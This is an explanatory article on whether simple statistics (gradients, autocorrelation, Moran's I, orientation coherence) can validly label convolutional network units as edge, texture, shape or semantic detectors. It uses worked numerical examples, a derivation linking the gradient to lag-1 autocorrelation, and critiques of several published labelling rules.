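# Labelling neural network units as edge, texture, shape or semantic detectors from simple statistics, and testing whether the labels are valid

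## What does it mean to call a unit an edge, texture, shape or semantic detector?

A convolutional neural network is a program that learns, usually from labelled examples, to recognise what is in an image. It has a stack of layers, each with dozens or hundreds of units. Training sets the numbers inside the units, so nobody decides in advance what any one unit should respond to. Researchers who want to know what a network has learned often sort its units into detectors for edges, textures, shapes and semantic content, such as dogs or beds. Such a label may rest on months of experiments with a single unit, or on a fixed rule that computes one or two simple statistics from the unit's filter or output and applies a threshold. A label assigned by such a rule is called heuristic here, because the rule doesn't test what drives the unit or what the unit does.

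### From image to activation map

A colour image enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides a small block of weights, called a filter, across these grids. At every position it multiplies the weights by the numbers beneath them, adds up the products and a constant, and in most networks sets a negative result to zero. For filter k this gives

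Aₖ(i, j) = max(0, bₖ + Σ Wₖ(c, u, v) · X(c, i + u, j + v))

where X is the input, W the weights and b the constant. The sum runs over the input's channels c and over the positions u and v inside the filter. The grid Aₖ is the activation map, the record of how strongly the filter responded at each place in one image. *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (2017) works with a filter 5 pixels wide and an image of 32 by 32 pixels. Each value in the map then depends on 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 numbers, and without padding at the borders the map measures 28 by 28. The next layer takes all the maps of this one as its input channels and repeats the operation.

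Here, a unit is one channel, meaning one filter applied at every position. In a layer without spatial layout, it is one neuron with a single value. Some researchers use "neuron" only for a single position within a map, as Feucht and Bau (2024) point out in *Neuron Interpretation*.

The receptive field is the region of the image that can affect a unit's response at one position. In the first layer it is as wide as the filter. Further up it widens, because each position draws on several positions of the maps below, and each of those already covers a patch of the image. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2025) gives the rule for computing it, which comes from Araujo and colleagues. Start at the unit with a width of 1 and work back towards the image. At each layer with filter width k and step size s (the stride), replace the width r by

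s · r + (k − s).

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, for example, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) trained a network to recognise scenes. Its first filters are 11 pixels wide and move in steps of 4. A pooling layer then keeps the largest value in each window of 3, moving in steps of 2. Working backwards, one pooling unit covers a width of 2 · 1 + (3 − 2) = 3 filter outputs, which together cover 4 · 3 + (11 − 4) = 19 pixels of the image.

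Zhou and colleagues also measured how much of that region affects a unit's response. They took the images that activated the unit most, covered a small patch of each image at about 5,000 different positions, and recorded how much the response changed.

| Layer | Activation map | Receptive field in theory (pixels wide) | Measured (pixels wide) |
|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 27 × 27 | 19 | 17.8 |
| pool2 | 13 × 13 | 67 | 37.4 |
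| conv3 | 13 × 13 | 99 | 52.1 |
| conv4 | 13 × 13 | 131 | 60.0 |
| pool5 | 6 × 6 | 195 | 72.0 |

By the last row, the measured region has about a seventh of the theoretical area. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) explains that this gap arises because pixels near the centre have far more influence than those near the rim. The influence falls off roughly as a Gaussian curve.

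Depth therefore limits the size of the features a unit can detect. *Should You Go Deeper?* (2021) points out that a unit cannot extract a feature larger than its receptive field, so a unit with a 19-pixel receptive field cannot respond to a whole bed that spans 100 pixels. This limit does not determine which smaller features a unit detects, and a unit whose receptive field covers almost the whole image may still respond to a patch of blue.

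### What each label requires

A unit fits a label only if some changes to the image alter its response (selectivity) and others leave the response roughly the same (invariance).

An edge detector responds to a boundary in luminance or colour at a particular orientation and position. Rotating the boundary by ninety degrees or moving it well out of position should sharply reduce the response, and a uniform patch should produce none.

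A texture detector responds to a repeated or statistical pattern, such as gravel or knitting, anywhere in its receptive field. The exact position of each pebble doesn't matter, so the response should hold if an image of gravel is cut into pieces and shuffled, as long as the pieces are large compared with the pebbles.

A shape detector responds to an arrangement of contours regardless of the surface, so shuffling the image should disrupt its response. A circle detector, for example, must respond to a plate, a car wheel and a ring drawn in ink, but not to the same arcs when they are scattered.

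A semantic detector responds to a category despite changes in appearance. A dog detector, for example, should respond to dogs seen from the front or the side, in sun or shade, with shaggy or short hair. These images share no single texture or outline, so a unit that responds to fur is not a semantic detector, even if all the images that activate it most strongly show dogs.

A unit need not fit exactly one of these definitions. *Integrative characterization of the topography of V4 neural codes* (2025) sorted neurons in V4, a middle stage of the primate visual system, by whether they preferred texture or two-dimensional shape and whether they preferred flat or solid-looking stimuli. Some neurons preferred both texture and solid-looking stimuli, a combination that the study counts as inconsistent. Verbal descriptions can also mix categories. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*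 (2026), the language model Gemma described a neuron for "branches" by the rough texture of branches and by their organic shapes, and human participants also mentioned colour. To classify this neuron as a texture or shape detector, someone would have to separate its response to the texture of bark from its response to the shape of branches.

### Where the vocabulary came from

The idea of a feature detector reached engineers in 1959, according to Barlow's *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons* (1969), when Jerome Lettvin and his associates announced that five classes of cell in the frog's retina each responded to a different pattern of light. Barlow had recorded from such cells himself and at first could hardly believe the finding.

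David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered the edge detector proper by accident. In 1958 they began recording from single cells in the visual cortex of cats, and for about a month they made almost no progress using spots of light. Hubel (1981), in *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, describes how a cell suddenly fired "like a machine gun" as they slid a glass slide with a black dot into the projector. The cell was responding to the faint straight shadow that the edge of the slide cast on the retina, not to the dot, and it responded only when the line was within a narrow range of orientations. Hubel and Wiesel then spent months ruling out an optical artefact.

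Hubel and Wiesel distinguished two kinds of cell. A simple cell responds to a line or edge at a particular place and orientation, but not to a line at right angles to that orientation or to diffuse light. A complex cell also prefers one orientation, but responds wherever the line falls within its receptive field. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that a complex cell does this by pooling many simple cells with the same orientation and slightly different positions. Barlow described the scheme in terms of logic. A cell that needs both halves of a bar performs something like an "and", while a cell that responds to a bar in any of several positions performs something like an "or". Stacking the two operations gives units that are both more selective and more tolerant, which is roughly what a semantic detector would have to be.

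*Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* (2026) traces the development from these findings to Fukushima's 1980 model and then to the first convolutional networks in 1989. Meanwhile, engineers had their own detectors that needed little computation. They found edges by convolving an image with a derivative filter and thresholding the result, and they classified textures with banks of Gabor filters, which are small striped patches at various orientations and scales.

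Both traditions describe features that become more complex with depth. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* places edges and simple textures in the first layers, more complex textures and patterns in later ones, and objects or their parts in the last convolutional layers. Zhou and colleagues found the same progression when crowd workers sorted units into six categories, from simple elements to scenes. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) gives a standard summary of the brain in much the same order, with oriented edges in the first visual area, contours and textures in the next two, curvature and shape fragments in V4, and faces in a region further on. These accounts describe what is common at a given depth, so a unit's layer alone does not justify giving it a label.

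Hubel and Wiesel labelled cells in the cat based on how they responded when the stimulus was moved, turned and removed. Barlow thought the hard part of recognising a pattern was avoiding a response to stimuli that share some of its features. A researcher who calls a network unit an "edge detector" just because its activation map is striped hasn't tested how the unit responds to such changes, or whether it also responds to similar stimuli.

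### Three claims under one label

Suppose a unit halfway through a network is labelled a "texture detector" because its activation maps for photographs of brick walls show a fine, evenly repeating pattern.

In its weakest sense, calling a unit a texture detector means only that its activation maps have a repeating pattern, which anyone can check by recomputing the statistics. But the repetition can come from the image. In a picture of a brick wall, a unit that responds to a single horizontal edge will respond at every line of mortar and produce an evenly striped map, even though it is an edge detector by the definitions above.

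Most readers will take the label to mean more, namely that brick texture is what drives the unit. This is a claim about inputs, and photographs of walls are poor evidence for it, since brick tends to arrive together with straight lines, a reddish colour and buildings. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, make the same point with apples: if only the red ones are ripe, a response to redness passes for a response to ripeness. They split the claim into separate quantities. Write s for the feature of interest, n for some other feature and r for the response. H is entropy, the uncertainty about a variable, and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. Then

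sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)

specificity = I(s; r) / H(r)

invariance to n = 1 − I(n; r | s) / H(r | s)

where the bar means "given that s is known". Sensitivity asks how well one could infer the feature from the response, and specificity how much of the response's variation the feature accounts for.

Now suppose that half of the test images show brick, that all the brick is red and nothing else is, and that the unit responds only to red. The unit then responds to every image of brick and to no others, so I(s; r), H(s) and H(r) are all 1 bit, and it scores 1 for both sensitivity and specificity to brick. Its invariance to colour is undefined, because the formula gives 1 − 0/0. Once we know whether an image shows brick, neither colour nor response varies, so these images can't show whether the response depends on colour. If we add grey brick and red cloth until all four combinations of brick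 and colour are equally common, sensitivity to brick drops to 0 and invariance to colour is also 0, even though the unit hasn't changed.

On the strongest reading, calling a unit a texture detector means that the network uses it to register texture when producing an answer. Even a unit that responds because of brick texture could fail to meet this standard. Later layers might give its output almost no weight, or they might use it to find where a wall stops and the sky begins, which is closer to outlining than to recognising a material. Pohl and colleagues write that "use implies causality", and they most value evidence from changing the response itself while holding the stimulus fixed. For example, electrically stimulating neurons that prefer one direction of motion biases a monkey's reports towards that direction. The usual counterpart in a network is ablation, which means setting the unit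 to zero or to its mean and measuring how the output changes.

A unit's activity is only a rough guide to how much the network relies on it for a task. *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation* (2025) found a correlation of 0.66 between the two, and many highly active units had low importance.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) states the general rule using computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder. Observed correlations are on the lowest rung and the effects of deliberate changes are on the next, and evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on the rung above. The paper is about language models, but the rule applies here too. It also limits what an ablation can show. If removing the brick unit lowers the score for "castle" on the images tested, that shows an effect on those images,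 but it does not show that the unit is *the* mechanism for anything.

### What hangs on the difference

The distinction matters because people act on labels. *Learned Features* gives the example of a network that has to tell huskies from wolves. If we could see that its "husky" unit depends on a "snow" unit in the layer below, we could predict errors on photographs with snowy backgrounds. But this explanation is only as accurate as the label "snow". Suppose the unit responds to any large pale area. An engineer who trusts the label will collect pictures of dogs in snow, and the network will still fail on overexposed photographs of dogs on beaches.

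Accurate labels matter even more when they are used to choose which units to remove. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) reports an attempt to remove certain concepts from the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 by switching off the neurons identified with them. With all 14 "Dog" neurons off, the model could still draw dogs, so other parts of it must also have held what it needed to draw them. Switching off the 23 "Van Gogh" neurons helped to remove the painter's style, but it also degraded images for unrelated prompts such as "Realistic Man". The paper suggests that those neurons also held information about other concepts, which would make them polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input.

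## How are spatial gradients and autocorrelation turned into labels?

To label units from simple statistics, a researcher starts with a grid of numbers for each unit, puts the grids on a common scale, and computes a gradient and an autocorrelation on each. The researcher then averages the results over many images and compares the averages with thresholds. A few dozen lines of code can do this for every unit in a network.

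Each step is ordinary image processing. The rule that combines the steps labels a unit "edge" if the gradient is high and "texture" if the autocorrelation is high. An initial search found no standard published source for this rule, so the version below is generic and leaves the thresholds open. Several recent papers use similar rules, but they disagree about what a high autocorrelation means.

### Which grid to measure

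Computing the statistics on the filter itself takes the least computation, because it doesn't require running the network. A first-layer filter has one slice of weights for each colour, so we can view it as a small picture. A deeper filter has one slice for each channel of the layer below. A 3×3 filter with 128 input channels therefore has 128 slices of nine weights each, and nine weights are too few to show much of a pattern. We also have to choose whether to average the slices before computing the statistics or to compute the statistics on each slice and average the results.

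Activation maps are available at every convolutional layer, but they change with the images. The remaining option is to compute statistics on the pixels of the image patches that activate the unit most. These statistics describe the patches, and we can use them to describe the unit only if the patches share something that other patches lack.

The choice of grid can reverse the result. Take a unit that reads a row of numbers, subtracts each value from the value to its right, and sets negative results to zero. It is about the simplest possible edge detector, and it responds to upward steps. Let the input patch be the row 00001111, with the last value counting as a neighbour of the first. The activation map is then 00010000. The correlation between neighbouring values (formula below) is 0.50 for the patch, −0.14 for the map, and −1 for the filter, whose two weights are −1 and +1. A threshold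 on autocorrelation could therefore put this unit in different classes depending on which grid the researcher used.

### Rescaling and averaging

Some units have larger activations than others for reasons unrelated to what they detect, since the next layer can offset a doubled activation by halving the weight it gives that unit. Doubling an activation map doubles its gradient but doesn't change its autocorrelation, so gradients need to be put on a common scale before they are compared across units.

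Each map can be divided by its largest value, or its mean can be subtracted and the result divided by the standard deviation. Both conventions are reasonable, but they rank maps differently. Consider a step, 00001111, and a spike, 00010000. If the last and first values count as neighbours, both rows have a mean difference between neighbours of 0.25. Both also have a largest value of 1, so they tie when divided by it. When divided by the standard deviation instead, the step scores 0.50 and the spike 0.76, so a threshold of 0.6 labels only the spike as an edge.

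A unit that stays at zero for a whole image has no variance, so its autocorrelation for that image is 0/0, which is undefined. The researcher has to drop such images, so the average for a rarely active unit is computed from the few images that activate it.

The result also depends on whether the researcher computes the gradient before or after averaging across images. Suppose a unit's map is 00110011 for one image and 11001100 for another. The mean difference between neighbours is 0.50 in each map, so the average of the two statistics is also 0.50. If the researcher averages the maps first, every value becomes 0.5 and the gradient is zero.

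### The formulas

Write A(i, j) for the value of the grid at row i and column j, Ā for its mean and N for the number of positions. The mean gradient magnitude is

G(A) = (1/N) Σ √[(A(i, j+1) − A(i, j))² + (A(i+1, j) − A(i, j))²]

For a single row this reduces to the mean absolute difference between neighbours.

The normalised autocorrelation at a lag of p rows and q columns is

ρ(p, q) = Σ (A(i, j) − Ā)(A(i+p, j+q) − Ā) / Σ (A(i, j) − Ā)²

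The numerator compares the grid with a shifted copy of itself. The result is 1 when the copy matches exactly, about 0 when the overlapping values are unrelated, and −1 when every high value lines up with an equally low one.

The formula assumes that the grid wraps around at its borders. Real maps don't wrap, so a shift leaves some positions without a partner, and the researcher has to divide the numerator and the denominator each by its own number of terms. In late layers, the maps can be so small that a shift leaves few pairs. The last pooling layer in the scene network of Zhou and colleagues produces 6 by 6 maps, where a shift of 4 columns leaves only 12 pairs, compared with 621 in the 27 by 27 maps of the first pooling layer. The researcher also has to convert the lag into image pixels. Neighbouring positions in the first pooling layer are 8 pixels apart in the photograph, so a lag of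 1 there covers 8 times the distance it does on the raw image.

Moran's I, a statistic that comes from geography, combines many short lags in one number. Number the positions from 1 to N, write zₘ for the value at position m and z̄ for the mean, and let wₘₙ be a weight that is large for close pairs of positions and zero for a position paired with itself. With W as the sum of all the weights,

Moran = (N/W) · Σ wₘₙ (zₘ − z̄)(zₙ − z̄) / Σ (zₘ − z̄)²

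If the weight is 1 for immediate neighbours and 0 for all other pairs, and the grid wraps around, Moran's I is the average of the lag-1 autocorrelations along the rows and the columns. Its relative, Geary's C, uses squared differences in place of products:

Geary = ((N − 1)/2W) · Σ wₘₙ (zₘ − zₙ)² / Σ (zₘ − z̄)²

Values near 0 mean that neighbours are alike, values around 1 mean no autocorrelation, and larger values mean that neighbours tend to differ. The numerator is in effect a squared gradient, which suggests that gradient and autocorrelation overlap.

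In *Focus Is All You Need*, Gallego, Gehrig and Scaramuzza (2019) apply both indices and a squared form of the gradient magnitude to images from event cameras, which record changes of brightness at each pixel instead of whole frames. If software estimates the camera's motion correctly, the recorded changes line up into thin, sharp lines, so a sharpness score can guide the estimate. Gallego and colleagues weight pairs of pixels by a Gaussian about one pixel wide and look for the motion that minimises Moran's I, because an edge puts dissimilar values side by side. On one recording, with the camera turning at up to about 670 degrees per second, the typical error was 17.83 degrees per second when they maximised the gradient measure and 24.28 when they minimised Moran's I. This is good evidence that both statistics track sharpness, but it doesn't show whether they can be used to identify what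 a unit detects.

Neither statistic records direction. For that, a researcher can use the structure tensor, a small table of averaged gradient products. Write gx and gy for the horizontal and vertical differences at each position, and let Jxx = Σ gx², Jyy = Σ gy² and Jxy = Σ gx·gy. Orientation coherence is then

coherence = √[(Jxx − Jyy)² + 4Jxy²] / (Jxx + Jyy)

It is 1 when all the gradients lie along one line and 0 when no direction dominates. (Some versions square the ratio.) An equivalent method is to draw each gradient as an arrow of length gx² + gy² at twice the gradient's angle, add the arrows, and divide the length of the resulting arrow by the sum of the individual lengths. Edges at 0 and 180 degrees have the same orientation, but without the doubling their opposite gradients would cancel.

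A single straight edge and a field of parallel stripes both have a coherence of 1. The outline of a square has a coherence of 0 because half of its gradient is horizontal and half vertical, and a circle also scores 0. Coherence can therefore distinguish one orientation from many, but not an edge from a striped texture or a shape from a texture such as gravel.

### The rule and its leftovers

With these statistics in hand, the generic rule runs as follows.

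1. If the unit's average gradient is above a threshold, call it an edge detector.
2. Otherwise, if its autocorrelation at a chosen lag is above a second threshold, call it a texture detector.
3. Among the units that remain, call a unit a semantic detector if it sits in a late layer, responds to few images, or responds mainly to one class.
4. Call everything else a shape detector.

If a unit passes both of the first two tests, its label depends on which test the code runs first. For example, a unit with an evenly striped map can have both a high gradient and a high autocorrelation at a shift of one repeat, so it could be labelled either an edge detector or a texture detector.

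Thresholds can be absolute values or percentiles. If a percentile threshold labels the top third of units by gradient as edge detectors, then a third of the units in any network will get that label, even if the network is untrained.

None of the four steps tests whether a unit responds to an arrangement of contours, as a shape detector must. A unit is labelled "shape" if it has a modest gradient, a modest autocorrelation and no strong preference among classes, but a unit that barely responds to anything can also meet these criteria.

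*Improved Robustness and Functional Localization in Topographic CNNs through Weight Similarity* (Truong and Hasson, 2025) uses a labelling rule whose leftover class, "flat", can include units with responses that are not flat. Truong and Hasson trained small networks containing a layer of 121 units and showed each unit rings of 13 different sizes. They labelled a unit "increasing" or "decreasing" if its response had a linear correlation with ring size stronger than 0.8 in either direction, "bandpass" if instead a bell curve explained more than half of the variation in its responses, and "flat" otherwise. A unit that responded strongly to small and large rings but weakly to middling ones could fail both tests and be labelled "flat". Because Truong and Hasson varied the stimulus and recorded the response, their positive labels describe how the units behave, whereas the generic rule's positive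 labels describe only how a grid looks.

For the semantic class, the usual measures are sparsity and class selectivity. One common index of class selectivity takes the unit's mean response μ₁ to its favourite class and its mean response μ₂ to all the other classes, and computes

selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

A unit that averages 0.6 on dogs and 0.2 on everything else scores 0.5. The fur detector from earlier would score well here too.

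Miličević and Grbić (2025), in *NM-Hebb*, measure sparsity by the "high-activation fraction", the share of images on which a unit's peak response reaches at least 80 percent of the highest peak in a reference set. A low fraction means the unit is selective. However, the measure depends heavily on that single highest peak. If a unit peaks at 1 on half of 1,000 images and stays at zero on the rest, its fraction is 0.5. If one unusual image that drives the unit to 2 is added to the set, only that image passes the 80 percent mark. The fraction drops to about 0.001, and the unit appears highly selective even though it responds to half of all images.

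### Three rows of eight numbers

Three rows of eight values that wrap around illustrate the first two steps. The rows contain a step in value, a set of stripes and a bump, which we would probably label by eye as an edge, a texture and a small blob.

| Row | Mean absolute difference | Lag 1 | Lag 2 | Lag 3 | Lag 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 00001111 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | −1 |
| Stripes 00110011 | 0.50 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
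| Bump 00111000 | 0.25 | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.60 | −0.60 |

Two of the step's eight neighbouring pairs differ by 1, one in the middle and one at the wrap, so the mean absolute difference is 2/8 = 0.25. The mean of the row is 0.5, so every value lies 0.5 above or below it. At lag 1, the six matching pairs contribute +0.25 each and the two differing pairs contribute −0.25 each, for a sum of 1. Dividing this by the total squared deviation of 2 gives an autocorrelation of 0.50.

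With a threshold of 0.4 for both the gradient and the lag-1 autocorrelation, the rule labels the stripes, which are really a texture, as an edge because they have the highest gradient. The step, which is really an edge, fails the gradient test but passes the autocorrelation test, so the rule labels it a texture. It also labels the bump a texture.

Moving the thresholds doesn't help, because the stripes have a higher gradient than the step but a lower autocorrelation at lag 1. The stripes can be identified by their autocorrelation of 1 at lag 4, where the shifted copy matches the original exactly. A better rule would check for high autocorrelation at some lag beyond 1 before testing the gradient. On these rows, any autocorrelation threshold between 0 and 1 would then pick out only the stripes.

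Even this repair depends on the size of the grid. A row that wraps around has no ends, so 00001111 is a set of stripes that repeats every eight values, but the row is too short to show the repeat. In a 6 by 6 map from a late layer, a pattern that repeats every 5 positions will look like an edge or a bump for the same reason. Orientation coherence would not help either, because stacking copies of each row to make an image gives all three images a coherence of 1.

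### Published relatives

The generic rule treats high autocorrelation as a sign of texture, but Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, treat it as a sign of nearly the opposite. They trained a network on ordinary photographs to imitate the outputs of a second network that had learned from event-camera recordings, expecting it to pick up a preference for edges and outlines. They then sorted its 64 first-layer filters into three types and assigned each a role: smooth filters in a single colour estimate broad illumination, filters split between two nearly complementary colours find boundaries between differently coloured objects, and striped filters, like the Gabor filters of classical image processing, detect edges.

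Kihara and colleagues give no threshold for sorting the filters and don't report how many fall into each type. To support the sorting numerically, they report the correlation between adjacent weights over all 64 filters together. It was 0.575 in the network that learned only by imitation and 0.391 in an ordinary network. The correlation between the three colour slices of a filter was also higher in the imitation network, at 0.747 compared with 0.549. They interpret the higher values as smoother structure that follows contours and suppresses fine texture.

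An average over a layer cannot support the label of any one filter in it. A smooth single-colour blob raises the correlation between adjacent weights at least as much as a striped edge detector does, so the average of 0.575 could come from a layer with many edge detectors or with few. A third network in the paper learned mostly from the correct labels and partly by imitation, and its adjacent-weight correlation was 0.398, hardly different from the ordinary network's. Yet when shape and texture pointed to different answers, it followed shape in 37.5 percent of its decisions, against 21.2 percent for the ordinary network. Kihara and colleagues accept that the statistic barely reflects this difference in behaviour, and treat the filter measurements as one diagnostic among several.

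The filters could also be smoother because the imitation-only network saw lightly altered photographs during training, while the ordinary network saw heavily altered ones. Kihara and colleagues argue that this is unlikely to explain the smoothness, but they report no control run to test it.

The paper tests whole networks rather than the labels of single units. The closest it comes to testing single units is a display of early activation maps as an image's colours rotate, with boxes around the channels whose response changes. This checks whether each channel depends on colour, but the paper doesn't connect the result to the three types, and nobody presented edges to the filters with the edge label.

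Gallego and colleagues treat low autocorrelation as a sign of an edge. High autocorrelation goes with edge-finding filters for Kihara and colleagues, and indicates texture in the generic rule. These readings are compatible because the first concerns thin lines in an image, the second the weights of a filter, and the third a pattern that repeats at some distance. But a threshold such as "autocorrelation above 0.5" is meaningful only for a stated grid and lag.

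Miličević and Grbić come closer to a true labelling rule, and they publish both thresholds. They added two biologically inspired terms to the training of small image networks and wanted to show that this made the filters more orderly, so they defined a "speckle rate", the share of filters that look like noise. They shift and scale each filter to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then apply a Fourier transform, which splits it into waves of different fineness and direction. A filter counts as speckle if at least 60 percent of its power lies in the outer half of the frequency range, where the waves are fine, and if the doubled-angle average described above is 0.20 or less, which means the waves' directions are spread out.

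In a middle layer of ResNet-18, a standard network, the speckle rate fell from 64 to 18 percent on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it fell from 67 to 17 percent. On TinyImageNet, which has slightly larger images, it started at only 9 percent and fell below 2 percent.

These are large drops, but the filters in that layer are only 3 by 3, so the Fourier transform of each has just nine components. One is the mean, which the rescaling has set to zero, and the other eight all lie in the outer half of the frequency range. Unless the filters are first padded with zeros, every one scores 100 percent on the 60 percent test, and the label depends only on direction.

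Direction alone is a poor test for noise, because a filter can be structured without favouring any direction. For example, a classic spot detector has 8 in the centre and −1 in the eight positions around it. Its power is equal in all eight components, so its direction score is 0 and the rule labels it speckle.

The pass rate for pure noise depends on how the 128 slices of each filter are handled. A single slice of independent random numbers passes the direction test only about 16 percent of the time, because in such a small grid the power is usually uneven across directions by chance. Adding up the power over all 128 slices first cancels these chance differences, and practically every random filter passes. Miličević and Grbić don't state which method they used or report the rate for an untrained network, so it is hard to know whether 64 percent is far above or far below what noise would give.

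An independent check of some units used Network Dissection, which compares activation maps with image regions that people have labelled. The number of filters matching a texture rose from 74 to 314 out of 512 on CIFAR-10. These filters are in the network's final block, but the speckle rate comes from a much earlier layer. The check therefore supports a claim about texture in late units but doesn't test the speckle label.

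The generic rule defines shape only by elimination. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting V1 Population Activity via Image–Neural Latent Representation Alignment*, define it directly with a formula, although they apply it to image patches rather than network units. They trained a model to match images with the activity of about 10,000 neurons in the primary visual cortex of each of four mice. They then covered small regions of each image with a soft-edged mask to test which ones affected the model's matching, and found about six per image.

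Within each region they extracted the edges, thinned them to lines one pixel wide and computed two quantities. R measures how well the directions of the lines agree, from 0 to 1. T, the tortuosity, is the length of a line divided by the straight distance between its ends, averaged over the lines in the region. The Shape-Texture Index is

index = R − [1 − exp(−α(T − 1))]

where α is a positive constant that sets how quickly wiggly lines count as texture. Aligned, straight lines push the index towards 1, which means shape. Scattered, winding lines push it towards −1, which means texture. In all four mice the values centred near zero and spread widely, and Wang and colleagues conclude that most of the regions mix shape and texture.

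The formula for R uses the angle of each line, measured from one end to the other, without doubling it. Two parallel lines should agree perfectly, but R is 0 if the software traces them in opposite directions. Two lines at right angles, which disagree as much as lines can, may score 0.71.

Even with the angles corrected, the index can mislabel simple patterns. A patch of corduroy consists of straight, parallel ridges. If the software traces them all the same way, R is 1, T is close to 1, and the index is close to 1, so a clear example of texture scores as pure shape. The rim of a plate with one small gap in it is a single long line whose ends nearly touch. Its R is 1 because there is only one line, but its tortuosity is very high, so the index is near 0 and the plate counts as half texture. Wang and colleagues show examples of regions with high and low scores, but they report no test on patches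 whose correct label is known in advance. Values centred on zero could therefore mean that the regions mix shape and texture, or that the index often fails to distinguish them.

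## What do the two statistics measure, and what do they miss?

The generic rule calls a unit an edge detector if its maps have a high gradient and a texture detector if they have a high autocorrelation. The rule only makes sense if the two statistics can vary independently, but at a lag of one position each can be calculated from the other.

### Gradient and lag-1 autocorrelation are one measurement

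Take a row of N values that wraps around, and write a(i) for A(i) − Ā, the distance of each value from the mean. The autocovariance at lag h is

R(h) = (1/N) Σ a(i) · a(i+h)

so R(0) is the variance, and the autocorrelation ρ(h) is R(h)/R(0). Now expand the mean squared difference between neighbours:

(1/N) Σ (a(i+1) − a(i))² = (1/N) Σ a(i+1)² + (1/N) Σ a(i)² − (2/N) Σ a(i) · a(i+1)

Because the row wraps around, the first two terms on the right both equal R(0). The last is −2R(1). The mean squared difference is therefore 2(R(0) − R(1)), and dividing by the variance gives

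normalised squared gradient = 2(1 − ρ(1)).

For the step 00001111 from the last section, the mean squared difference and the variance are both 0.25, so the normalised gradient is 1. The lag-1 autocorrelation is 0.5, and 2(1 − 0.5) is also 1.

On a two-dimensional map, the horizontal and vertical differences each contribute such a term. The normalised squared gradient is then 4(1 − M), where M is Moran's I for immediate neighbours, the average of the lag-1 autocorrelations along the rows and the columns. (Real maps don't wrap around, so the two sides differ slightly, and they differ most on small maps.)

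A rule that compares the two statistics therefore puts two thresholds on one axis. Suppose it labels a unit "edge" when the normalised squared gradient is above 2, which means M is below 0.5, and "texture" when M is above 0.7. Only units with M between 0.5 and 0.7 are left for "shape" and "semantic". If the researcher lowers the texture threshold to 0.4, every unit that fails the edge test passes the texture test, so the rule can never label a unit "shape" or "semantic".

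If the researcher doesn't normalise the variance, the gradient equals the variance multiplied by 2(1 − ρ(1)). It then depends on how strongly the unit's response varies as well as on ρ(1), but the variance gives no information about the form of the map.

The identity is exact only for the squared gradient. Many implementations average the unsquared gradient, which, for a given squared gradient, is smaller when the change is concentrated in a few sharp jumps. The step and the staircase 10011221, which climbs from 0 to 2 in two stages and comes down in two, both have a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.5 and a normalised squared gradient of 1. But the mean absolute difference, divided by the standard deviation, is 0.50 for the step and 0.71 for the staircase. A threshold of 0.6 would therefore label the staircase an edge and reject the step, when it should do the reverse.

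Longer lags add information because each lag is a separate measurement. The same derivation gives 2(R(0) − R(h)) for the mean squared difference at any lag h. In the three-row example, the autocorrelation at lag 4 identified the stripes. A rule that used the autocorrelation at every lag might therefore separate the labels.

### What the autocorrelation leaves out

Any row of numbers can be built by adding up waves. Each wave has a frequency k, which is the number of times it repeats along the row, a power P(k), which is its share of the variance, and a phase, which fixes where its peaks fall. The Wiener–Khinchin theorem connects these to the autocovariance. For a row that wraps around,

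R(h) = Σ P(k) · cos(2πkh/N)

where the sum runs over all frequencies except zero. Knowing R at every lag is equivalent to knowing the power at every frequency, and the phases don't appear in the formula. Substituting it into the identity above shows what the squared gradient measures:

2(R(0) − R(1)) = Σ P(k) · 2(1 − cos(2πk/N))

The factor 2(1 − cos(2πk/N)) is near 0 for slow waves and reaches 4 for the fastest wave the grid can represent, so the squared gradient measures how much of the map's variation is fine-grained.

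Phase determines where the edges are. The row 00001111 combines a slow wave that completes one cycle, with 85 percent of the variance, and a faster wave that completes three, with the other 15 percent. Both waves rise at the same place, which makes a sharp jump. If we turn the faster wave upside down, its power stays the same, but it now falls where the slow wave rises. After we rescale the result and add a constant, it is the staircase 10011221. The two rows have the same autocorrelation at every lag, although only the first has a sharp edge.

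In that example the unsquared gradient still differs. It doesn't in the following pair:

| Row | Squared or absolute difference | Lag 1 | Lag 2 | Lag 3 | Lag 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11011000 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 11100100 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The first row has two blocks of two ones, separated by a single zero. The second has a block of three ones and an isolated one. Neither shifting nor reversing turns one row into the other. But both rows have two pairs of ones 1 position apart, one pair 2 apart, two pairs 3 apart and one pair 4 apart, so no threshold on any gradient or autocorrelation can separate them.

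This pair comes from crystallography, where X-ray measurements record the power of the waves scattered by a crystal but not their phases. Jedrzejewski and Johnson (2013), in *The Structure of Z-related sets*, credit it to A. L. Patterson, who published it in 1944. They also count how often distinct patterns share an autocorrelation. On a ring of 8 positions, this is the only pair that does. On a ring of 24 with ten positions filled, 7,715 autocorrelations each belong to two or more patterns. Erickson and Jones (2024), in *Homometric subsets of $\mathbb{Z}_n$ with cardinality 5*, classified every case with five filled positions and found six families of pairs and one family of triples.

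Orientation coherence has the same limitation. The gradient products in the structure tensor are averages of products of values a step or two apart, so they can also be written in terms of R. Coherence adds information about direction, but it can't show whether the waves line up to form an edge.

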